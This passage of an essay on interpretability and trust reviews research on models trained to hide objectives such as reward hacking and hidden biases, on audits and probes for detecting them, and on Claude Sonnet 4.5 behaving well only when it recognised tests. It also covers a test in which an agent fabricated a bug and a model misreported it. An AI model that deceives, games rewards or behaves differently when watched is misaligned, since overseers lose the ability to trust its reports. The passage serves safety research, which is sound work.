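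Some critics think this approach gives up too much. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that if interpretability has to compete with behavioural methods on practical tasks, the work that survives will be whatever scored well, whether or not it produced any understanding. A commenter on the DeepMind post objects to choosing research by its expected payoff, since Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would be used. The first objection is serious for anyone who wants process knowledge, because a researcher can fix a model's behaviour without knowing why the fix worked. The DeepMind team replies that a proxy task can itself test understanding. If researchers believe that a single direction in a model's activations controls whether it refuses harmful requests, they can remove that direction and see whether the model stops refusing. But passing that test confirms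 a claim about one direction without providing the explanation of the model that the critics wanted.

### Nanda's case against relying on interpretability

Neel Nanda, a member of the DeepMind team and the first author of the study of addition modulo 113, had already argued for lower expectations in a post about AI safety, *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. Nanda (2025) rejects his earlier view that safety depends on looking inside a model. The reasoning behind that view was that a deceptive model could say whatever its testers wanted to hear, but faking its internal computations would be much harder. Nanda agrees that behavioural tests have deep flaws, but he thinks interpretability has equally deep flaws and that people have judged it less strictly.

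Researchers have no correct description of a network's computations to check their results against, so they can't easily tell when a tool has missed a feature or mislabeled it. A model may contain many rare special cases and half-learned rules alongside its tidy structure. A sufficiently capable model might also learn to compute in ways that the usual tools can't interpret.

The most important problem for trust is proving that a model lacks something, such as deception. Researchers who find a circuit for deception have learned something important. If they search and find nothing, they may have overlooked it, and nobody knows whether they would need to understand 90% of the model or 99.99% to rule it out. One commenter suggested running only the part of the model that people understand and leaving out the rest, along with any deception in it. Someone pointed out in reply that the "understood"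 part may not be fully understood, because a feature's label may not be quite accurate and the feature's exact strength could carry information that the label leaves out.

Nanda recommends a portfolio of imperfect safeguards, with interpretability as one of them. Among methods that examine a model's internals, he is keenest on the *probe*, a simple classifier that researchers train to recognise something, such as deception, from a model's activations. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he called probes a "really simple, really boring technique" that works. Probes use so little compute that they can run all the time, and when one flags something, a more compute-intensive check can follow, such as having a second model read the conversation. He would still be "shocked" if probes could give more than 99% confidence on new generations of models in unfamiliar situations.

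A safeguard with a fairly high error rate can be worth having if it fails in different cases from the others. Suppose a behavioural test misses 10% of dangerous conversations and a probe misses 20%. If the two kinds of error are unrelated, only 2% of dangerous conversations get past both. If the probe misses every conversation that the test misses, adding it catches no more of them. The argument for combining internal and behavioural methods therefore depends on how much their errors overlap, which researchers have to find out by experiment.

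### Audits of models with a known secret

The most direct way to measure what internal tools contribute is to hide something in a model and ask people to find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They gave a language model the objective of reward hacking, which means getting high scores from its grading system without doing what the scores are supposed to measure. They then trained it to conceal this objective. Four teams who did not know the objective investigated the model, and three found it.

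That result shows that an audit can succeed, but the number of successful teams doesn't show how much of the success came from internal tools and how much from ordinary questioning. The same people also can't repeat the audit once they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with a software agent that can repeat the search as often as necessary. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. For example, one version subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives only positive feedback to anyone who works at Anthropic.

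Half of the models learned their behaviour from documents that described it, and half from sample conversations that demonstrated it. Sheshadri and colleagues then trained all of them not to confess, using a milder method for some and a stronger one for others. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the model it was investigating, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. It made ten guesses after each investigation, which counted as a success if any guess was right. It investigated each model 16 times with each tool.

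With chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools were all behavioural. In the most effective one, a helper model wrote many different text openings, and the model under investigation continued them outside the usual chat format. This raised the success rate to 58.0%. The rate was 53.2% when the model wrote the user's next message instead of its own reply, and 51.6% when it was given the first words of its answer. These techniques helped only when a helper model generated varied prompts. Without that help, the investigator did no better with them than with chat.

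The five internal tools included sparse autoencoders and activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's activations in words. The internal tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, which had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession. The best behavioural tool reached 86.6% on the same group. The internal tools made almost no difference on models that had learned from conversations and had the milder training, and they lowered success by between 3 and 4 percentage points on models with the stronger training.

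One of the hidden behaviours was scepticism about laws to regulate AI. In the easiest group, the investigator found it in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder, 14 with activation oracles, and 15 with each of two of the behavioural tools. The autoencoder showed active features for AI governance and for criticism of government, so the investigator asked about AI policy, and the model's answers confirmed the bias.

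Another model cheated at impossible programming problems by writing code that passed the tests without solving the problems. The autoencoder showed features in this model for the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator saw them and kept asking general questions about coding. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. Their figures therefore measure the investigator as well as the tools, and they expect that more capable agents may narrow the gap.

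The ranking is also uncertain for other reasons. The autoencoders and activation oracles examined the models' activations on 50 general prompts, where a behaviour that appears only with Anthropic staff may have left little trace. None of the internal tools helped to find that behaviour. On the other hand, Sheshadri and colleagues warn that behaviours added by narrow training may be easier to detect than those that emerge on their own, which would make all the tools look better than they are. They also cite an audit by Taylor and colleagues in which behavioural access was not enough to identify models deliberately underperforming on tests. Internal tools may be more useful when a model behaves differently because someone is testing it.

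### Internal evidence before a release

Anthropic ran into that problem with Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests fell unexpectedly to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it behaved well when it recognised one. The score was therefore weak evidence of how it would behave in ordinary use.

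Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic tried to reduce this awareness with a technique called steering. They used the difference between the model's activations on two contrasting prompts as a direction for "this is a test", then subtracted it from the activations while the model took the tests. The rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders, which researchers had hoped would supply cleaner directions for concepts, did not work better than this simple method.

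The experiment supports the conclusion that the 0% score was not good evidence of how the model behaves when it doesn't detect a test. Lindsey's team reached this conclusion without knowing how the model detects tests or how it chooses what to do next. The experiment doesn't establish 8% as the true rate, because the subtraction only partly removed the model's awareness of being tested, and steering can cause bad behaviour as a side effect. The result also depended on the choice of direction, since some directions stopped the model from mentioning that it was in a test without making it behave any worse.

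Lindsey also led the work that traced the Dallas prompt, so the ambitious and modest positions do not belong to two separate groups. He and Nanda contributed to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), along with researchers from many other organisations.

Anthropic publishes its overall judgement of each new model in a system card, which reports the tests it ran before release. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated July, reports "no new concerning alignment properties" compared with the earlier Claude Fable 5, which the company had rated as a very low risk. In its later card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low rather than very low". It attributes the change to recent disclosures of incidents involving its models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations.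 These are conclusions about risk, and a company can revise them in response to a model's behaviour, as Anthropic did here, without claiming to know the model's algorithm.

### Shen's argument that trust does not need interpretability

Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, argues that interpretability is neither necessary nor sufficient for trust. Doctors rely on electrocardiogram machines without knowing how they work, and patients gradually come to trust their pacemakers. For Shen, trusting an AI system means expecting it to fulfil a "contract" that specifies the tasks, the kind of data and what counts as success. The degree of trust is the probability of success given the available evidence about the system's behaviour.

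Shen then ranks the access a person can have to a model. At level 0 they don't know it exists, at level 1 they can run it only to a limited extent, at level 2 they can run it as much as they like, and at level 3 they can also see how it works. Shen argues that level 3 access, and therefore interpretability, is unnecessary for assessing whether the model will fulfil the contract. The contract concerns only behaviour, and a person with level 2 access can observe the model's behaviour on any task and any data.

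For the other half of the claim, Shen imagines someone who can inspect a model but can't run it. Programmers trust a very short program after reading it, but they test a long one no matter how carefully they have read it. Regulators require trials of a new drug even when the theory behind it is convincing. Some programs have behaviour that nobody can determine without running them.

Few people who hold the modest position would dispute that second half, since they want internal evidence in addition to tests. The first half is weaker in practice than it looks, because someone who can run a model on any input still has to know which inputs to try. Shen is clearly right about addition modulo 113, where a computer can check every case, but nobody can try every prompt that a language model might receive. Amodei makes this point about jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into giving information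 it is supposed to withhold. He argues that people can currently find jailbreaks only by trying prompts, but if they could see inside the model, they might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically.

A commenter on Nanda's post makes the more general point that a safe model and a dangerous one can give identical answers to every input testers try and still differ on others. The difference between the models would not matter if they agreed on every possible input, but testers see only some of them. A good test record therefore supports trust in new situations only if they resemble the ones already tested. Claude Sonnet 4.5 shows how that assumption can fail, because being in a test itself changed the model's behaviour.

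Shen accepts some of this. When nobody can get data from the situations that matter, people have to infer the model's behavior there from other evidence, which can include knowledge of how it works. That knowledge can also save a great deal of testing, as when Gao and colleagues used the bracket-closing circuit to go straight to testing long lists.

Shen's definition also settles part of the question in advance, because if trust is a prediction about behaviour, evidence about behaviour must in principle be enough. Someone who has tested a model thoroughly may be right to rely on it, but they still don't know whether its algorithm is sound. Shen would reply that this ignorance is harmless and that a feeling of understanding can do damage. In experiments he cites, people trusted transparent models more even when those models performed worse, and they were less able to correct the models' mistakes.

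### What one feature can establish

Defenders of the modest position have to concede that a detected feature passes none of the four tests for process knowledge on its own. A direction for "this is a test" is not a procedure, so it gives a person no steps to follow or to judge for fit with the situation or the goal. A list of a thousand such features would fail in the same way unless someone also showed how they work together.

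A feature can still show that a model's process is unsound, because one bad step is enough. To show that the process is sound, researchers have to account for every step that matters. Shen agrees, despite his doubts about interpretability, and gives the example of an image classifier that identified chocolate sauce by looking for spoons. Dozens of reassuring facts about that classifier would not establish that it works well, but its reliance on spoons is a strong reason to expect mistakes on pictures of chocolate sauce without them.

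Evidence of a bad step can also be wrong. When Sheshadri and colleagues steered models towards honesty, the models often admitted to faults they did not have. The investigator followed these false leads, and its success rate fell from 35.5% to 22.3%. Before treating a feature as evidence against a model, researchers need to show that it affects the output and that they have understood what it represents. The obvious check for the spoon classifier is to show it chocolate sauce without a spoon.

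## The view that a mechanism is not a reason

Experiments on the chocolate-sauce classifier can establish that spoons cause it to answer "chocolate sauce", but not that a spoon is poor evidence of chocolate sauce. People know it is poor evidence because they know that spoons also turn up next to soup. Sceptics generalise from cases like this one, arguing that however much researchers learn about what caused an output, they may still not know the reasons for it.

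### The argument in four steps

1. A mechanism consists of the parts of a network and the causal interactions that produce an output, so a description of the mechanism states what caused the output.
2. A reason is a consideration that counts in favour of an answer or action.
3. Causal facts alone do not settle whether one thing counts in favour of another.
4. A complete circuit diagram could therefore leave the network's reasons unknown.

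Step 1 fits the way philosophers of science use the term "mechanism". *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2026) applies that usage to neural networks. Someone who knows the whole mechanism knows how a decision came about, but not necessarily whether it was a good decision.

Step 3 is easiest to see with people. Suppose two people believe it is raining, one because she saw wet umbrellas and the other because he took a drug that causes the belief. A neuroscientist could trace both beliefs through the brain in equal detail. Only the wet umbrellas are a reason to believe it is raining, and the neuroscientist knows this from experience of umbrellas rather than from the brain scans.

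The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars gave the contrast its best-known form in *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956). He argued that when people call a state knowledge, they are placing it in the "logical space of reasons", in which people justify what they say, rather than describing it empirically. For Sellars, a reliable response is not enough for knowledge. A thermometer responds reliably to heat, but it can't offer the heat as grounds for its reading, or notice that a reading of 30 degrees conflicts with the snow outside.

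*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem in language models, using three imagined circuits that withhold information. One hides from regulators that the model can write malware, another suppresses the home addresses of public figures, and the third withholds a possible diagnosis from a user with chest pain and sends them to emergency care. Researchers might label all three "deceptive", because each conceals something the model could have said. Developers should remove the circuit that misleads regulators and keep the others, but they need to know something about regulation, privacy and medicine to see why.

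Daniel Dennett's three stances suggest where reasons come into an explanation. A person can predict a chess computer's next move by calculating the currents in its chips, which is the physical stance, or by working through its program, which is the design stance. Most opponents instead take the intentional stance. They assume that the computer wants to win and knows the position, work out its best move, and expect it to play that. Only the intentional stance refers to the computer's reasons, and circuit research mostly belongs to the design stance.

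Dennett's view only partly supports the sceptic, though. He held that a system has beliefs and goals if attributing them to it lets people predict its behaviour reliably in many situations. If he was right, people could discover a network's reasons by watching what it does, with or without a circuit diagram.

The argument also uses "reason" in two senses. In step 2, a reason is something that actually counts in favour of the answer, as a glossy brown liquid counts in favour of chocolate sauce. In step 4, "the network's reasons" are whatever the network treats as counting in favour, which could include bad reasons such as the presence of a spoon. If the conclusion is only about good reasons, it is true but poses little threat to interpretability. A circuit diagram doesn't need to contain facts about desserts, because a person who applies tests 3 and 4 supplies them. The conclusion threatens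 interpretability only if causal facts also fail to determine what the network treats as a reason.

### Reasons that are also causes

When Donald Davidson published *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* in 1963, many philosophers thought that giving the reasons for an action made sense of it without saying what caused it. Davidson argued that the reasons also cause the action. When someone flips a switch to light a room, their reason consists of wanting the room to be lit and believing that flipping the switch will light it.

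Davidson's main argument was that a person can have a reason to do something, and do it, but not for that reason. Suppose a bank clerk refuses a loan. She knows that the applicant's income is too low, and she also dislikes people from his part of town. Either would make sense of the refusal. If she acted on only one of them, something must distinguish it from the other, and Davidson saw no better explanation than that it caused her to refuse.

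If Davidson is right, causal evidence helps to identify reasons, and interpretability researchers are well placed to collect it. If a network made the clerk's decision, they could suppress its representation of income, then its representation of the neighbourhood, and see which change reversed the refusal. A list of past refusals might not distinguish the two reasons if poorer applicants mostly came from the same part of town.

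But this reply does not refute all of step 3. The clerk's dislike counts as her reason for refusing only because it is a dislike of people from a certain place. Someone who knew only that a particular brain state had caused the refusal could not say what her reason was, or whether she had one. They would also need to know what the state was about, which philosophers call its *content*.

Davidson later added that states with the right content can cause an outcome in the wrong way. He described a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope and knows that he could do this by letting go. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire and belief caused the man to fall, but he did not let go for that reason. Ablation faces a similar difficulty, because removing a state can change an output in ways unrelated to what the state represents.

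A mechanism can therefore realise a reason if its states have the right content and affect the output in a way that fits that content. Whether researchers can find a network's reasons depends largely on whether they can find out what its internal states represent.

### What gives an activation its content

Williams and colleagues point out that researchers use "feature" both for something inside the model, such as a direction in its activations, and for the property of the input that it stands for, such as being a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers call the first the *vehicle* and the second the *content*. Researchers can locate a vehicle by experiment, but identifying its content also requires a theory of what makes one thing represent another.

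Chalmers (2025) writes in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* that most theories of content rely on information, use or both. If content depends on information, an activation represents cats when it correlates with cats under the relevant conditions, perhaps those of training. If content depends on use, the activation represents cats when it drives behaviour directed at cats, such as talking about them. Interpretability researchers already collect evidence of both correlation and use, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi's conditions for representation require both.

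The two kinds of evidence can support different conclusions about what a unit represents. If nearly every training picture of chocolate sauce included a spoon, a classifier might have a unit that responds to the shape of a spoon and leads directly to the answer "chocolate sauce". Judged by what activates it, the unit represents spoons, so the classifier detects a spoon correctly and draws a bad inference from it. If the unit is judged instead by the answer it produces, it represents chocolate sauce, and the classifier simply mistakes spoons for sauce. The wiring and the errors are the same under both descriptions, but only the first gives the classifier a reason for its answer, even if it is a bad one.

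Chalmers reports a widespread view that neither information nor use can give a complete theory of content. Information works well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy, and use often leaves several contents equally possible. Many philosophers also think that content depends partly on a system's surroundings. Hilary Putnam imagined a planet where a different liquid looks and behaves exactly like water. When people there say "water", they mean that liquid, even if everything inside their heads is the same as in the heads of people on Earth.

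If the same is true of networks, two identical networks in different surroundings could represent different things, and their circuit diagrams would not show the difference. This is probably the best support for step 4, but it matters less in practice. Chalmers suggests also giving the interpreter facts about the surroundings, or using a description such as "the clear liquid around here", which would usually explain the behaviour just as well.

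Research on whether language models have beliefs suggests that experiments can at least narrow the options. Williams and colleagues describe how, in 2023, two groups trained probes to tell from a model's activations whether a statement was true. One group called this extracting the model's "internal belief". The philosophers Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann objected that the probes often failed on new kinds of statement. They also argued that a state that carries information is a belief only if the model uses it to guide behaviour. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark then built new datasets to address the first objection, and intervened on the activations to test whether the model used them. Herrmann and Levinstein now propose four criteria for belief that a representation can satisfy to varying degrees.

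### From concepts to beliefs and goals

Even when a feature's content is known, that content is usually a concept, such as rain. A belief or goal involves a whole proposition, such as "it will rain today", and an attitude towards it. Chalmers calls the attempt to find these attitudes *propositional interpretability*, and gives two examples of why finding concepts is not enough. If "kill" and "humans" are both active in a model, it could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". A model might also represent the proposition that a certain group is often denied loans either because it believes this is true or because it aims to make it true.

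Davidson described a reason for action as a goal combined with a belief about how to achieve it. A list of a model's active features might include every concept involved without showing which proposition is the belief and which is the goal.

Chalmers proposes *thought logging* as a long-term research goal. A second system would take in the facts about a model's computation, and perhaps its surroundings, and list the model's beliefs, goals and other attitudes as they changed. In his example, the log of a chess program records the goal of winning, then a judgement with 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, then the goal of making that move, and finally the move itself. No log could be complete, because anyone who believes that it is raining arguably also believes that it is raining or snowing, that it is raining or Tuesday, and so on without end. The log would have to include only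 attitudes that are active at the time or otherwise important.

He also describes *reason logging*, which would add a link wherever one attitude played a substantial role in forming another. These links are partly causal, so the proposal fits Davidson's account better than the sceptic's. A log would still record only what the model treated as a reason, and a person would have to judge whether that reason was good.

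In 1974, the philosopher David Lewis posed the similar problem of working out what an imaginary man called Karl believes, desires and means, given all the physical facts about him. Lewis said this was not a real-life task, since nobody has all those facts about a person. Researchers do have nearly all the computational facts about a network, but Chalmers thinks they lack both a complete theory for getting from those facts to attitudes such as beliefs and desires, and a broad and reliable technique for doing it.

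Existing techniques supply parts of what a log would need. The philosopher's review includes work by Kevin Meng and colleagues, who found activations that were crucial to a language model's completing "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". They edited the corresponding layer so that the model completed the sentence with "Rome". The edited model's output also recommended flying to Rome to see the tower, which looks like a change of belief. But the model did not complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower", as someone with that belief might. The method also handles only one fact at a time, which researchers have to choose in advance.

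Probes can detect whole propositions in restricted settings. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on the board game Othello and found that they could read the position of the pieces from its activations. When they changed the representation of a black piece to that of a white one, the network's moves changed to suit the altered board. Researchers can train such probes only if they already know whether each proposition is true, which is easy on a game board but much harder in ordinary conversation. There is also no obvious way yet to extend probes from beliefs to goals.

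Sparse autoencoders don't require researchers to choose what to look for, so they suit an open-ended log better. But researchers can't expect to find a separate feature for every proposition, so they would need to work out how a feature for "Australia" and one for "hot" combine into "Australia is hot". Some features may not represent concepts. Anthropic found a "sycophancy" feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that was active when the model flattered people, but as Chalmers notes, a flatterer need not be thinking about flattery, or even have the concept. The model's written reasoning does state goals and beliefs in sentences, but it can omit or misstate what produced the answer.

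Critics might object that a language model has no mind and so no beliefs to log. Chalmers avoids this dispute by using a broader notion of attitude that does not require a mind. In this sense, a thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has the goal of making it 70. This broader notion makes the project easier to start, but it weakens the reply to the sceptic. The thermostat's attitudes explain why it turns on the heating, yet few people would say it took the cold as a reason. A log of such attitudes could help predict a model's behaviour while leaving Sellars's question open.

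A log would also omit things that a circuit diagram includes. The Clock and Pizza networks would produce almost the same log, listing the two numbers and their sum. It would not show the Pizza network's weakness on certain inputs. Chalmers accepts that an algorithmic explanation will often predict behaviour better, but he claims that attitudes can explain why a system acted in terms people can follow.

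### Measuring what a neuron favours

In *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025) try to compute reasons directly. They build on a mathematical theory in which each reason counts for some propositions and against others, with a certain strength, and several reasons can add up. Their method assigns such a reason to every neuron in a network.

For a network that recognises handwritten digits, they take a sample of 1,024 pictures with their correct labels and record the neuron's activation on each. This list of activations is the neuron's *reasons vector*. A proposition, such as "the picture shows a 3", corresponds to the set of pictures for which it is true. The method then has three steps:

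1. Give every picture in the sample the same initial probability.
2. Multiply each picture's probability by e^x, where x is the neuron's activation on that picture, and rescale the results so that they add up to 1. Pictures on which the neuron is more active become more probable.
3. Compare the odds of the proposition before and after. The strength is ½ log(new odds / old odds).

Suppose there are only four pictures, two of which show a 3, and the neuron's activation is 2 on the 3s and 0 on the others. The odds of a 3 start at 1 to 1, and multiplying them by e² makes them about 7.4 to 1. Half the natural logarithm of e² is 1, so the neuron favours "this is a 3" with a strength of 1. If its activation were the same on all four pictures, the strength would be 0.

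In Hornischer and Leitgeb's example, a neuron favours, with a strength of 2.36, the proposition that the picture shows a 3. This multiplies the odds of a 3 by about 112. If one picture in ten shows a 3, the probability rises from 10% to about 93%.

The calculation uses only the neuron's activations and the labels, so it measures a kind of correlation. A neuron that the rest of the network ignored could have a high score. The spoon unit would also score highly for the proposition "this is chocolate sauce" on any sample where spoons and sauce nearly always occur together. This need not count as an error, because a spoon is good evidence of sauce in that sample. But the sample alone can't establish whether a spoon is good evidence of sauce where someone wants to use the classifier.

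Hornischer and Leitgeb therefore tested whether the network uses the neurons as the scores suggest. For pictures of each digit, they reversed the activity of the 20 neurons in one layer that most strongly opposed that digit. This always changed the network's answer for nine of the ten digits. Making it give a particular wrong answer worked only about 60% of the time for most digits. In a small language model that classified film reviews, changing the neurons that most strongly favoured or opposed a positive verdict turned "positive" into "negative" in 97.9% of cases. That intervention was in the last layer, just before the output, so we can learn little from it about how the model weighed the words of the review.

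These experiments improve on the score alone by adding evidence of use to the evidence of correlation. But they don't justify reading the number as the weight the network gives to a reason. In many common networks, a programmer can double a neuron's activations and halve its outgoing connection weights without changing any output. In the four-picture example, this would raise the strength from 1 to 2 without changing the neuron's influence.

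The score also summarises a neuron's behaviour over the whole sample, but the question about the bank clerk was about a single decision. And the method covers only reasons for belief, so it leaves out the goals that reasons for action require.

Hornischer and Leitgeb's approach may still have practical value. They trained a digit-recognition network so that its output neurons favoured the correct digits more strongly, then added noise to the pictures designed to fool it. At one noise level, it got 44.6% of the digits right, compared with 27.1% for a network without the extra training. Both networks were more than 99% accurate on clean pictures.

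### Words that a model is ready to use

A more promising approach is to look for internal states that a model can use for many purposes. If someone believes that an animal is a spider, they can say so, work out how many legs it has, and decide whether to leave the room. A state that leads to only one fixed response seems less like a belief. Some philosophers, following Sellars, hold that a state's content consists in such connections with other states.

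Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for states of this kind in Anthropic's Claude models. They developed a tool, the *Jacobian lens*, that finds a direction in a model's activations for each word or word fragment in its vocabulary. To find these directions, they calculate how a small change in the activations h_ℓ at layer ℓ would affect the final layer's activations at the same position and later ones. They average this effect over a thousand prompts:

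J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

Multiplying a model's activations by J_ℓ and applying the usual output step gives a ranked list of words the model is disposed to produce, now or later. Averaging matters because it separates a general disposition to use a word from its effect in one sentence.

The researchers used the lens to find "spider" in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they replaced the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Similar swaps on 50 two-step questions produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

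Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the "spider" direction might already include a trace of "8", so that the swap changes the answer directly. They swapped the answers themselves for comparison. Swaps of intermediate concepts took effect in earlier layers than swaps of answers, as expected if the model first identifies the animal and then determines how many legs it has.

They also tested whether these directions matter more than the rest of the model's activity. Using a different method, they found a representation of each intermediate concept and split it into a part that the lens directions could express and a remainder. The lens part accounted for only about 10–15% of the representation's variance, but swapping it changed the answer as expected in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the much larger remainder. When they prevented the remainder from acting through the lens directions,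 its success rate fell to 6%.

The best evidence of flexible use comes from applying one swap to several questions. When the researchers replaced "France" with "China", the model gave China's capital, language or continent, depending on the question. In 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, such swaps worked 76 times, or 101 times at double strength. They worked most reliably for countries and poorly for number words.

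Another experiment separated flexible reasoning from routine processing. The model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers swapped its representation of "Spanish" for "French" while it read the question. The model named French as the language of the passage and gave Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. Evidently, its writing was guided by another representation of the language, which the swap did not change.

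Gurnee and colleagues compare these findings with global workspace theory, which proposes that people are conscious of information when the brain makes it available to many processes at once. They take no position on whether the models have experiences. Anthropic invited a commentary from Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, they call the result a landmark but say that sudden, all-or-nothing entry into the workspace "remains to be fully demonstrated". The comparison doesn't depend on whether the model is conscious. It matters for a theory of reasons because the same state can contribute to reports, inferences and choices.

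The lens is limited as a way of finding reasons. Its directions account for at most 10% of the variance in the model's activations, and the model does routine tasks without them, so the list of words leaves out much of the model's processing. The lens also finds only single words and fragments. When the model detects a prompt injection, an instruction hidden in its input, the lens shows "prompt" and "injection" separately. It finds almost nothing meaningful in the first third of the layers, and Gurnee and colleagues can't completely rule out that it is missing something there.

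A word is also not a proposition, let alone a belief or goal. When the researchers told a model to ignore a concept while it copied out a sentence, the concept appeared in the lens more often than when they did not mention it. Finding "trick" in the lens could therefore mean that the model is planning a trick, has noticed one, or is trying not to think about one. Swapping words and observing the effects helps to distinguish these possibilities, although the lens alone does not show which attitude the model has. The lens has made some intermediate steps in a model's reasoning visible, but it has not closed the gap that Chalmers identified.

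### Whether trust in a process requires reasons

An operator can apply Lee and See's definition of process for automation to a dairy pump without knowing the pump's reasons. The operator has to know the pump's rule and that milk must stay hot long enough to be safe. The consideration that counts in favour of the rule is a fact about bacteria, which the operator can appreciate whether or not anything in the pump represents it.

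The same goes for networks that do narrow, well-defined tasks. The researchers who worked out how a network does modular addition supplied the justification themselves, using trigonometry. People could have process knowledge of this network even if all four steps of the sceptic's argument were sound.

But Lee and See also connect process with integrity, a term from research on trust between people. It means the degree to which someone adheres to principles acceptable to the person trusting them. It would be odd to judge integrity without considering reasons. A shopkeeper who gives the right change only because a police officer is watching acts as an honest one would, but a customer who knew the reason would expect different behavior once the officer left.

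This reading fits systems that people trust to act on their behalf in situations nobody listed in advance. An assistant with access to someone's email and bank account has to choose how to reach a goal as well as carry out steps, and its user can't check each choice against a specification. The user would want to know whether it avoids deception in general or only when it detects a test. To answer that, researchers need some account of its goals and beliefs. Williams and colleagues note that philosophers usually define deception as intentionally causing a false belief, so even searching for a deception circuit assumes that researchers can recognise an intention, or something that functions like one.

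Such an account has to identify states that represent the relevant facts and aims, and that would continue to guide behaviour in the same way when circumstances change. It need not settle whether the assistant has a mind or belongs in Sellars's space of reasons. This is a lower standard than the sceptic's, but a diagram of which features were active on one prompt falls well short of it.

Gurnee and colleagues provide some evidence that researchers could study integrity in this way. They took partly completed tasks, added a question asking Claude Haiku 4.5 to reflect on what it was doing, and trained it to answer with relevant ethical principles. They then tested it without asking it to reflect. In one test, the model had to write the progress report after a software agent had failed to find a bug and secretly created one. The model's average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale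 from 0 for a full admission to 1 for presenting the bug as real.

After the training, words such as "ethical" and "honestly" appeared more often in the lens before the model began to write. When the researchers removed 176 directions for such words, the score rose to 0.22. Removing them from the untrained model made no difference. So the model's honesty in this test depended on internal representations connected with honesty. This is roughly what one would hope for in a system that follows a principle. In a second test, which gave the model a hidden instruction to mislead the user, removing such directions reversed only part of the improvement.

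The experiment does not establish what the model was aiming at. Its training taught it what to say if someone asked about its principles, so it may report the fabricated bug because it is honest or because it is prepared for a question about honesty. A customer could find out what the shopkeeper was aiming at by watching what he does when the police officer leaves. To test the model in a similar way, researchers would need cases in which it represented both that honesty was relevant and that nobody would ever ask.

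## How much of a model's behaviour the circuits explain

A researcher can explain one behaviour of a model correctly and leave nearly everything else unexplained. Someone who relies on the model for varied work therefore needs to know the explanation's coverage, which is the share of the model's behaviour, including its errors, that the explanation accounts for. Coverage can be poor because the explanation holds for only a few prompts, omits parts of the network that helped to produce the answer, or accounts for the model's right answers but not its mistakes. An explanation can do well in one respect and badly in another, so a single percentage can mislead.

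### Coverage across prompts

In March 2025, Lindsey and colleagues estimated that attribution graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried on one model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They say the share is difficult to quantify precisely, and "satisfying" was their own judgement. They also chose which prompts to try, so the share may differ for the prompts that users send.

The published cases, including the Dallas prompt and the rhyming couplet, are successes that the researchers selected. Lindsey and colleagues call them a biased sample, shaped by what their tools can detect, and say that even these cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

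A circuit may explain only part of how a model reaches an answer, because the model can use several routes at once. Lindsey and colleagues found parallel routes on almost every prompt they investigated. When a prompt asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, features specific to Jordan promoted "basketball", but so did a more general route that the word "sport" triggered. A researcher can find one route, confirm it by experiment, and miss another that matters more.

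Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to exploit the biases of its grading system. One bias favoured chocolate in recipes, even where it didn't belong. When a user asked for the best ingredient in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". Lindsey and colleagues had already found features that represented the grader's biases, and suppressing them changed the answer to "vegetables". The graph showed that these features contributed only weakly and that stronger routes ran to "chocolate" from ordinary cooking features, such as those for herbs, so the suppression result could easily have been mistaken for a complete explanation. The model had apparently learned a fixed habit of mentioning chocolate as well as a general strategy of pleasing the grader, and a developer who removed only the strategy might leave the habit in place.

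### Why the model read one word and not another

The attribution graphs of March 2025 also left out the computation of attention scores, which determine how much an attention head reads from each position in the text. The graphs don't explain these scores because researchers hold the attention patterns fixed when they build a graph.

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which this omission hides the most interesting step. When a prompt mentions an Aunt Sally and ends with a second "Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku completes it with "Sally". The original graph contained a strong connection from the first "Sally" to the answer, but didn't show why the model drew on that word rather than any other. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer "B" back to the letter B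 in the list of options, which doesn't explain how the model knew that B was correct. Kamath and colleagues say that for many prompts the missing information made the graphs "useless".

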